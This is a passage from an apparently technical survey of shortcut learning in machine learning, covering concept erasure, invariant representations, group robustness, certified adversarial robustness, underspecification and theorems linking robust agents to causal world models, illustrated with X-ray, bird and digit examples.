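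He and colleagues identify a more basic conflict that a better probe could not resolve. In their X-ray dataset, 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. Suppose a linear score is higher by d when the lung has collapsed, with or without a tube. If the score depended only on the lung, its average would be 0.77d higher for images with a tube. A method that deletes the tube from the representation by making the two averages equal must therefore make any useful linear score depend on the tube, lowering it by 0.77d for patients with a tube relative to patients with the same diagnosis and no tube.

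He and colleagues prove that the conflict arises whenever the label and the concept are associated. Makar's weights avoid the conflict by removing the association first. He and colleagues instead remove the differences between averages separately within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that a linear detector of collapsed lungs had lost under the standard method. Chest tubes became little or no easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

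Equal averages don't protect against non-linear classifiers, which can use other differences between the groups. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces a method that gradually removes these differences and measures how much useful information is lost along the way. Representations from more capable models lost less, because they keep different features better separated. In a simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), non-linear removal kept the concept undetectable and preserved unrelated information almost perfectly, but it degraded related information more as the overlap with the concept grew.

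### Independent representations with large errors

Representation independence is not sufficient for safe prediction either. A representation that is the same for every patient is independent of everything but useless, and this failure would show up in training. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where the failure does not show up in training. The paper studies domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled data in one domain, such as a hospital, and has to work in another where it has only unlabelled data.

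In their example, the input is a single number x. In the training domain, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. In the new domain, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 for everything between −½ and 3/2 is right in both. Now suppose a representation adds 1 to each number in the training domain and subtracts 1 from each number in the new one. Both sets of numbers are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the representation is independent of the domain. But the label is now 1 above ½ in the training domain and 1 below ½ in the new one. Every classifier that uses this representation is wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect in training is always wrong in the new domain.

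Zhao and colleagues prove that three conditions together do guarantee low error in the new domain: low training error, similar input distributions across the two domains, and similar relations between input and label. When a method learns a representation, the last two conditions must hold for that representation. Matching the distributions can make the relations differ, as it did in the example.

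They also prove that independence has a cost when the label is more common in one domain. Let d be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the label distributions differ at least as much as the representations do, then

error in training domain + error in new domain ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(representations))².

Suppose 10 per cent of patients are ill at one hospital and 90 per cent at another. If the representation is independent of the hospital, the bound implies that the detector's error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least about 27 per cent. Simple counting gives a stricter bound of 80 per cent, because the detector must diagnose the same share of patients at both hospitals.

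In experiments with three datasets of digit images, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to make their representations of two datasets indistinguishable. Accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly at first, then declined gradually while accuracy on the training data kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) extends the lower bound to tasks with more than two labels and calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ between domains.

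Even when label frequencies are equal in both domains, a classifier can fail in the new domain despite using a representation that has the same distribution in both. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which each input is a point in a square. The training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and the new points lie in the other two. Suppose the label says whether a point is in the upper half. A representation that keeps only the horizontal position has the same distribution in both domains, but the rule "left means upper" is always right in training and always wrong in the new domain. A rule based on vertical position also fits the training data, and unlabelled points from the new domain are not enough to determine which rule is right.

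## Safety guarantees that do not imply reliance on the right features

A model can depend on a shortcut internally without harm if the shortcut never affects its output. But a guarantee about a model's outputs can hold even when those outputs rely on a shortcut, because every guarantee leaves something out. It may cover only the average case, only one of the model's two possible answers, or only one of several shortcuts. It may also use a measure of distance that has little to do with what the input shows.

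### Rare combinations

Reliability is an average, so it can hide errors on rare cases. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of a set of photographs, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A classifier that uses only the background is 95 per cent accurate on this set, but it is wrong on every photograph where the bird and background do not match.

Higher accuracy would rule this out. If a model's overall error rate is e and bird and background disagree in a share d of cases, its error rate on those cases is at most e/d. If d is 5 per cent, a model with 99 per cent accuracy gets at most a fifth of those cases wrong, but one with 95 per cent accuracy could get all of them wrong.

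Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset with these proportions. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They compared ordinary training with Group DRO, with each combination of bird and background as a group. The table gives accuracy on new images, with the average weighted to match the training data.

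| How training ended | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst combination | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| when the model fitted every training image | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| after a single pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

In the last row, two models with almost the same average accuracy differ by 79 percentage points on the worst combination. The first row shows that perfect training accuracy does not guarantee good performance on the worst combination either. Both models in that row classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, presumably because a large network can memorise so few pictures.

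Low error on every combination is a form of safety under distribution shift, because it limits the error on any mixture of the combinations. But this guarantee assumes that the images within each combination stay similar. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rarest combination in Waterbirds, most existing methods became notably less accurate on their worst combination.

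The correlation at which a model learns a shortcut seems to depend on the task. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language models trained by reinforcement learning learned to call a search tool on maths problems whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant cue, if the cue matched the task in at least 80 per cent of the training examples. They hardly did so at 70 per cent or below. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that methods for removing shortcuts brought no substantial benefit on a dataset of handwritten digits until the correlation exceeded 85 per cent. The results for chest X-rays were more variable, so neither figure is a safe limit for other tasks.

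### One-sided guarantees

Now consider a model that answers "gull" only if the bird is a gull *and* the background is water.

| Bird | Background | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gull | water | gull | yes |
| gull | land | not a gull | no |
| warbler | water | not a gull | yes |
| warbler | land | not a gull | yes |

The model's "gull" outputs are never false, so they are all safe in the epistemological sense, whichever worlds we count as nearby. But putting land behind the same gull changes the output, so the model relies on the background.

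There is no contradiction, because Vandenburgh's definition excludes alternatives with a different output, such as the gull over land. A test for output reliance compares the original picture with that alternative.

If half the birds are gulls and 5 per cent of the gulls are over land, the model is 97.5 per cent accurate and misses every gull over land. These misses are avoidable, because the photographs show gulls equally well over either background. If a gull over land is a relevant alternative, the model's correct "not a gull" outputs are unsafe, but a guarantee about "gull" outputs does not cover them.

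In medicine, a model can meet such a guarantee and still miss many cases. With the invented X-ray numbers, a detector that requires both an opacity and high shoulders would find 76 per cent of Covid patients when images are framed like those in the online collection, and 4 per cent when they are framed like the hospital's. Every positive diagnosis would be correct under either framing.

The gull model at least uses the bird, since replacing the gull with a warbler changes its answer. The nearby-worlds definition of safety does not require even that. A broken thermometer's readings are safe under this definition if a hidden helper keeps adjusting the temperature to match them.

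### Unnamed features

Invariance to one shortcut does not prevent reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying this problem. Each image shows a car, which the model must classify as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95 per cent of the training images. A classifier that used only the second object would be invariant to the background and 95 per cent accurate on those images, without using the car.

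Several training methods then received labels for the background but not for the object. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell, relative to its accuracy on images like the training data, when the background, the object, or both did not match the car.

| Training method | Only the background mismatched | Only the object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
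| Ordinary | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Retraining the last layer | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Training on a balanced subset | none | 36.4 | 35.8 |

Every method reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. This is probably because balancing the data by background leaves the object as informative as before, so a model that can no longer gain from the background gains more from the object. The methods were still worth using, since all of them reduced the loss when both cues were mismatched. With labels for both cues, one method cut all three losses to about two points or less, but its accuracy on familiar images was 89.0 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent for ordinary training.

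This remedy requires knowing what the shortcuts are. Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation images of cartons do, so the usual test could not reveal that models were using it. When they added a watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. The watermark may have obscured some objects, but it also raised the average predicted probability of "carton" by 7.6 percentage points. Training against reliance on texture made the network more dependent on the watermark when classifying cartons.

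Finding the images a model fails on does not show which features cause the failures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that the failures may come from one cue, from several, or from a lack of evidence for the right answer.

### The wrong distance

In research on adversarial attacks, a certificate with radius ε for an input x is a mathematical proof that the model's output is the same for every input within distance ε of x. *Certified robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the model's output is correct and has such a certificate.

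One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how quickly the model's score can change. Suppose the model answers "yes" when its score f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative. If the scores of any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them, the answer cannot change within a radius of

|f(x)| / K.

The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. A score of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.6 when K = 1 and 0.2 when K = 3.

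This kind of safety concerns the stability of the output, and its proof does not use the true label. *Invariance-based* adversarial examples change the true class but not the output, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits that first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1). If all the pixels in an image are already close to 0 or 1, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can affect the output. But someone could add grey strokes with a brightness of 0.4 that make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, and the classifier would round the strokes away and still answer "1".

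They also produced such examples automatically for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each test image, their algorithm searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then altered the test image to resemble that digit. One version of the algorithm changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of 784 on average, and the other changed each pixel by at most 0.3. Forty people then labelled the results. According to the paper's table, the true digit changed in 55 per cent of images in the first version and 21 per cent in the second, though the text gives 48 and 14 per cent.

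Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that training for robustness makes models more vulnerable to these attacks, but their results were mixed. In the second version, the undefended model was wrong on every successful example, so the robust models could hardly do worse. The follow-up by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, gives clearer evidence. On successful examples that changed few pixels, an undefended model agreed with people 80 per cent of the time, and the robust models between 27 and 58 per cent. The larger the changes a model was trained to resist, the less it agreed with people.

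Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model with a certified robust accuracy of 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically altered images within this limit, the model gave the original label for 96 per cent, but its labels matched the human labels for only 63 per cent. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, the match fell to 12 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The certificate was valid, but many of the changes it covered had turned one digit into another.

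A classifier that uses the wrong feature can even have a larger certified radius than one that uses the right feature. A simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical model has two features. The first is ½ or −½, and its sign determines the true class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the first in 95 per cent of the data. Changing each feature by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of the first but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore 95 per cent accurate with a certified radius of 0.99, whereas one that uses only the first cannot have a certified radius above ½. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a similar feature, because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and still does after changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

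A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone with such a measure could classify every image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues use this fact to prove that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

### Certification since 2020

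Certification has since become practical for much larger models. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is generally intractable (*LiST*, 2026), so researchers multiply the constants of the layers to get an upper bound. This bound can be far too high, which makes the certified radius very small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using layers that preserve distances, which keeps the bound for the whole network at 1. Its models have one to two billion parameters, compared with at most 32 million for most earlier models of this kind, and improve certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points. Another approach, randomized smoothing, averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input and gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

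*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends certificates to models that label every pixel in an image. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant can provide a certificate in a single run.

These advances have not changed what a certificate means. Hu and colleagues report their largest gain at a radius of 1, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.7. Changes within the radius will therefore seldom turn one object into another, which makes invariance-based attacks a minor concern. But replacing water with land is a far larger change, so a bird classifier that uses only the background could have a certificate for every image. A radius large enough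 to cover that replacement may also include changes to the true class.

### Equal scores, different features

Two models can also satisfy the same guarantee while using different features. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. One of these models may use the right features, but the procedure does not ensure that training will produce that one.

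Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infectious person would infect per day in a fully susceptible population, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D.

This rate is 0.1 if β = 0.3 and D = 5, and also if β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 6 per cent of the population are infected at the peak in the first and about 30 per cent in the second.

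To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Their average accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary test hardly predicted its score on the pixelated one.

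A further experiment examined features more directly by training 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. It measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, although all the versions had similar test scores. In another experiment, the performance of ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera they had not been trained on than on the standard test.

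Every model in a group learned from the same dataset, so biased data alone does not explain these differences. Because of them, evidence about one model's features may not apply to its replacement. A hospital that retrains a detector therefore still has to repeat any stress tests, even if the new model gets the same test score.

### When the features may not matter

The reliabilist reply is that features matter only if they make a model unreliable in practice. This reply is strongest where the setting is fixed and somebody monitors the results. D'Amour and colleagues recommend monitoring medical models in this way and testing them where doctors will use them.

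The reply works well for a camera that counts birds in a reserve. Suppose the camera's model uses only the background, and staff check 200 random pictures a week, in which they should find about 10 errors (5 per cent). If bird and background begin to disagree in 20 per cent of pictures, staff will find about 40 errors and can stop using the model after a week of bad counts. A rise from 5 to 7 per cent would add about four errors, which staff could easily mistake for chance, but it would barely affect the count.

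This case is favourable because staff can establish the right answer quickly, a week of errors is tolerable, and nobody gains by fooling the camera. An X-ray detector may meet none of these conditions. Confirming a diagnosis can take time, and a patient may receive the wrong treatment before anyone notices that the setting has changed.

Even in a setting that never changes, average accuracy is not enough if the errors always affect the same people. Suppose 5 per cent of a hospital's patients are too ill to stand and are X-rayed in bed, and a detector is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else. Its accuracy would stay at 95 per cent, so a monitor that tracked only this figure would never raise an alarm. To justify ignoring which features the detector uses, the hospital would have to check its accuracy separately for these patients, which requires knowing that a patient's position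 matters.

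## Conditions under which a guarantee does imply the right features

Safety here means safety under distribution shift, or low error on every distribution in a stated family. A model can meet many such guarantees while using a shortcut, but a rich enough family can rule the shortcut out. For example, suppose a hospital tests its disease detector on every combination of disease and patient position. If the detector is right on all of them, its output does not depend on position.

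### Right on every combination

Let T be the target feature, B the background and U everything else that affects the input, so the input is X(T, B, U). Suppose that a model f is correct on every combination:

f(X(t, b, u)) = t for all t, b and u.

For any two backgrounds b and b′, the outputs f(X(t, b, u)) and f(X(t, b′, u)) both equal t. Changing the background alone therefore never changes the output, while changing the target always does. All the model's predictions are also safe in the epistemological sense, because the model is right on every combination.

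Few models are always right, so we need a version that allows for errors. Suppose that B is independent of T and U, and that the model's error rate is at most ε. Now replace B with a new background B′, drawn at random from the same distribution, and keep T and U as they are. The new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, so the error rate on them is also at most ε. As before, at least one of two differing outputs must be wrong, so

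P(f(X(T, B, U)) ≠ f(X(T, B′, U))) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

If a model is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, redrawing the background changes its output in at most 2 per cent. A model can come close to this limit. Suppose a classifier that tells gulls from warblers is right on every picture with 99 of 100 equally common backgrounds and wrong on every picture with the other one. Its error rate is 1 per cent, and redrawing the background changes its output in 1.98 per cent of cases.

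The bound fails if target and background are correlated. When the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of pictures, a classifier that uses only the background has an error rate of 5 per cent. But if land and water backgrounds are equally common, replacing the background with a randomly chosen one changes the classifier's output half the time.

A very low error rate can limit how much a model depends on the background, even when bird and background are somewhat correlated. If both birds and both backgrounds are equally common, mismatched pictures make up 5 per cent of the data here, but would make up half without the correlation. Because they would be ten times as common, an error rate of ε on the correlated data could rise to at most 10ε on uncorrelated data. Redrawing the background could then change at most 20ε of the outputs. This limit is 10 per cent for a model with an error rate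 of 0.5 per cent, but at an error rate of 5 per cent it reaches 100 per cent and is uninformative.

Even with independence, the 2ε bound is an average over backgrounds, and the effect of a rare background can be much larger. If a background occurs in a share p of cases, the model's error rate on it can be as high as ε/p. Setting every picture to that background can therefore change up to ε + ε/p of the outputs. For example, if the error rate is 1 per cent and the background occurs in one picture in twenty, up to 21 per cent of the outputs can change.

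The bound is also weak for tasks on which nobody can achieve near-perfect accuracy. The opacity detector never changes its answer with the image source, but its error rate is 10 per cent, so the bound allows up to 20 per cent of its answers to change.

The argument does not rule out a model that relies on a feature that always accompanies the target. Suppose a test set contains every combination of car and background, but a cow stands next to every country car and never next to an urban one. A model that detects only cows would get every picture right. To rule this out, B has to include the cow, and the test set needs country cars without cows. The technician's stamp poses the same problem unless the test set includes unstamped images of disease.

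The proof shows that the model's outputs don't rely on the background. Because it covers only outputs, the model could still have internal dependence of the kind in Vandenburgh's model that computes x + 0.3xy.

### Features the shortcut does not affect

If a model is exactly invariant to a shortcut Z, a theorem by Fawkes and Evans limits which features it can use. In almost all causal models where every variable has finitely many values, a function is counterfactually invariant to Z only if its output depends solely on variables that Z does not affect, either directly or through other variables.

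"Almost all" means that exceptions exist but have zero volume. In the smallest case, a binary shortcut Z can affect a single binary input X. A causal model for X is then a list of four probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of the responses described earlier (always 0, always 1, copying Z and reversing it). Each list is a point in a tetrahedron with one response at each corner. A model that outputs X is invariant only if copying and reversing both have probability zero, which is true only along one edge. An edge has no volume, so a point chosen at random from the tetrahedron has probability zero of lying on it.

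The general proof extends this idea to any function that uses a variable affected by Z. For such a function, invariance is a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities. A polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. Fawkes and Evans rule out the first possibility by constructing a causal model in which the function is not invariant. In that model, Z switches the affected variable between two values that lead to different outputs, while everything else stays fixed. There are only finitely many functions, so all the exceptions together still have no volume. The earlier example, in which Z added 2 to a number without changing whether it was even, is one such exception.

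The theorem is very restrictive when the shortcut affects everything, because in almost all such models only constant functions are invariant. This matters for fairness, because many researchers argue that sex or race influences nearly everything on record about a person. A bank required to make counterfactually fair loan decisions would then have to give every applicant the same answer.

Although the same reasoning seems to rule out useful X-ray detectors, because a scanner's exposure setting affects every pixel, a detector can still work if a higher exposure brightens all pixels by the same amount. It can compare the brightness of neighbouring regions and give the same answer at any setting. Such uniform brightening has measure zero among all conceivable models of the pixels, but it may be roughly how a scanner works.

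The result therefore depends on which variables we put in the model. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) first infer objects and their attributes from the image and then look for causal relations among those, rather than assuming a causal graph over raw pixels. If "opacity" is such a variable and the exposure setting does not affect it, an invariant detector can use it.

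Even where the theorem applies, it rules out features but does not show that a model uses the target. It also requires exact invariance, which no finite test can confirm.

### Agents that adapt to every shift

A guarantee over a much larger family of shifts can reveal how the features are causally related. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that if an agent makes good decisions under enough shifts, those decisions determine a causal model of its environment. An agent here is any system that makes decisions based on observations and receives a score, called utility, for the outcome, such as a classifier that scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls below the best it could have achieved. An agent is safe in this setting if its regret is at most δ under every shift in the family.

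The family consists of all mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that does not depend on other variables, such as setting it to 1, reversing it or moving an object in an image sideways. A mixture applies different interventions with chosen probabilities, such as giving the disease to 30 per cent of patients and good health to the rest. The family also includes hiding some of the agent's observations.

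The theorem rests on several further assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that influences its utility. Most prediction tasks satisfy this.
- No single policy is best for every distribution.
- The environment variables include all common causes.
- Whoever reconstructs the causal model knows what the variables are and how the utility depends on them.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This does not weaken the conclusion, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder and requires at least the same knowledge.

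If the agent's regret is zero, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. This holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as before. One exception is a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but not its average, since no decision depends on it. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

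### How switches in policy reveal probabilities

The proof looks for the point at which the agent's best decision switches. We can illustrate this with the Covid example by supposing that we do not know what share s of Covid patients have an opacity, but can observe an optimal detector. We show it an image without an opacity and vary the share r of patients who have Covid. It answers "no Covid" when r is low and "Covid" when r is high. If healthy patients never have opacities, the two answers are equally good when

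r(1 − s) = 1 − r.

If the detector switches at r = 5/6, then s must be 80 per cent.

In general, Richens and Everitt mix the intervention they want to study with another under which a different decision is best, and vary the mixing probability until the agent's decision changes. Because they know the utility function, each change in decision gives an equation they can solve for an unknown probability. They start with the variables that directly influence the utility and then work back to their causes.

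An agent's decisions also show whether a feature is an effect of the disease or merely correlated with it. Suppose high shoulders accompany Covid only because of a common cause, such as the type of hospital. An intervention on the disease breaks that association, so afterwards an optimal detector ignores the shoulders. But if the feature is an effect of the disease, like Bellamy's hospital watermark, it stays informative and an optimal detector keeps using it. If the feature made enough difference to accuracy, a detector that treated both cases alike would have high regret in at least one.

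A robust agent may still use shortcuts along with the right features. In the original Covid data, accepting either opacities or the shoulders as a sign of Covid is more accurate than looking only for opacities. An agent with minimal regret would therefore use the shoulders as long as the association held, and stop once it knew that the association had ended. The guarantee does imply that the agent's decisions take account of which features are shortcuts.

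The theorem also does not apply to a detector that uses the same rule everywhere, because the second assumption means that no fixed rule is optimal under every shift. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

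Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent that chose between two decisions. They calculated the best decision in each case, and let the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision also satisfied the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the algorithm identified the right causal direction in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

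The simulation shows that the reconstruction tolerates considerable regret in very small environments. The simulation is not evidence that trained networks satisfy such a regret bound, because Richens and Everitt calculated the agents' decisions from the true causal models.

### Agents whose actions change the world

A self-driving car influences the traffic around it, which violates the first assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an algorithm that again finds the points where the best decision switches. This version requires an agent with optimal policies, not merely low regret. It also does not recover the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects, which for the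 car would include how its steering changes which lanes are free.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. Their agent can observe the whole environment and always reach any state from any other. It receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probability P of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

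√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability ½, if an agent handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.075. The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose. For instance, a robot might have to commit to opening a stiff door either at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. If its choice switches when k is about 70, the door opens on about 70 per cent of attempts.

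An algorithm can recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent that violates the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length they tested, the agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Their algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

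However, they also prove that an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities if it pursues only goals it must achieve with its next action. The theorem therefore implies little about a classifier that makes one-step decisions in a fixed setting.

Competence at many goals also requires less causal knowledge than competence under many shifts. Suppose each state of an environment consists of two variables, one of which causes the other at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each next state is, but these probabilities do not show which variable is the cause. A hospital system that performs well on many tasks in one hospital might therefore not encode whether an image feature is an effect of disease or only correlated with it. It would need to encode this only to perform well after interventions on the features.

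### The selection theorems of 2026

Two papers weaken the assumptions about the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and do not see their whole environment. A competent agent must therefore still encode how its environment works even if it randomises. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low *average* regret over a set of prediction tasks. Nayebi calls the results selection theorems because good performance on the tasks selects for certain internal structure.

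One of these theorems concerns a system's memory. Suppose two patients have identical X-rays today but different earlier ones, so that the same opacity has at least a 90 per cent chance of being a new infection in the first patient and at most a 10 per cent chance in the second, where it is probably an old scar. A system whose memory is the same for both patients must make the same bet about both, so it does badly on at least one. If such pairs make up 10 per cent of the test cases, Nayebi's bound implies an average regret of at least 4.4 per cent. A system with lower regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the patients. Unlike the all-combinations proof, this theorem constrains the inside of the system, but it does not rule out a shortcut there.

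How much an agent's choices reveal depends on the tasks. If the agent only has to bet on whether an event will happen, its bets show which side of 50 per cent the probability is on, so 60 and 90 per cent look the same. Nayebi instead offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and then varies the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that has no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 5 percentage points.

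Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes a distinction its tasks never test. If shoulders and opacities agree in every test case, a detector can perform well without telling them apart.

Nayebi proves that knowing the exact effects of every action is generally not enough to determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened to the same individual under a different action. An agent could therefore predict the results of every trial comparing the two treatments that have equal recovery rates and still encode nothing about which of them harms patients.

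### From behaviour to mechanism

The theorems do not prove that the agent has a component that is a world model, although the phrase "contain world models" suggests one. A detector could be just a lookup table, with an answer for every combination of image and disease frequency. For images without an opacity, the table changes from "no Covid" to "Covid" between the rows for 83 and 84 per cent. We can infer from this that about 80 per cent of Covid patients have an opacity, but the table does not store that number, and looking up an answer does not involve calculating it.

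Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone with the policy could answer the same causal questions as someone with the model. Levine (2026) stresses in the survey *Math for AI Safety* that their theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents the causal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues likewise do not claim that an agent uses the recovered model to plan.

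A lookup table large enough for a realistic environment would be impossible to build, so a compact system that performs equally well probably has some internal structure that reflects the environment. But this argument is about efficiency and is not part of the proofs. Direct evidence requires examining the network's internals. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations contained a representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

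Reconstruction is also ambiguous if we don't know the agent's goal because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a goal and a causal model. For example, a detector might diagnose Covid in borderline cases because it encodes a high probability of disease, or because its training penalised missed cases more heavily than false alarms.

The biggest obstacle to applying these theorems is the number of shifts they require. A binary variable allows four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Ten binary variables therefore allow more than a million combinations, even before we mix them. A developer who validates an X-ray detector at five other hospitals has tested five distributions, and probably none separates every feature from the disease. The theorem also assumes that we can observe the agent's exact policy under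 each shift. According to Levine, we still don't know how many observations a reconstruction would need if each showed only a single decision.

With fewer shifts, the inference can fail completely. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives two causal models that fit the same observed data but imply opposite decisions when someone intervenes on one variable. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a related result for goal-directed agents. If an agent is not competent on all the goals it could reach, its policy could look competent under a false model of the environment, and someone reconstructing a model from the policy might recover the false one.

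Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove this. The 2ε bound is more practical for a hospital worried about one particular shortcut, because using it does not require a causal model of the whole ward. To rule out heavy reliance on patient position, the hospital needs a low error rate on sick and healthy patients X-rayed in each position, with position unrelated to disease or to anything else that affects the image.

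## Testing a trained model for reliance on a shortcut

A hospital with no X-rays of healthy patients lying down cannot measure a detector's error rate on every combination of disease and position. It can still test the detector for output reliance by changing only the shortcut and checking whether the output changes. Output reliance can make a correct diagnosis unsafe in the epistemological sense, but it is not the opposite of safety in any sense.

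Checking the training data is the weakest test, because it can show that a shortcut is available but not whether a particular model uses it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with networks that each specialise in one image property, such as sharpness. If the sharpness network can separate a dataset's Covid images from the rest, a model trained on that dataset could use sharpness as a shortcut.

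### Attribution maps

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs with a method called Expected Gradients, which compares an X-ray x with reference images x′ of patients without Covid. The contribution of pixel i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the effect of a small change in that pixel on the model's score. The average runs over many reference images and over blends of each one with x.

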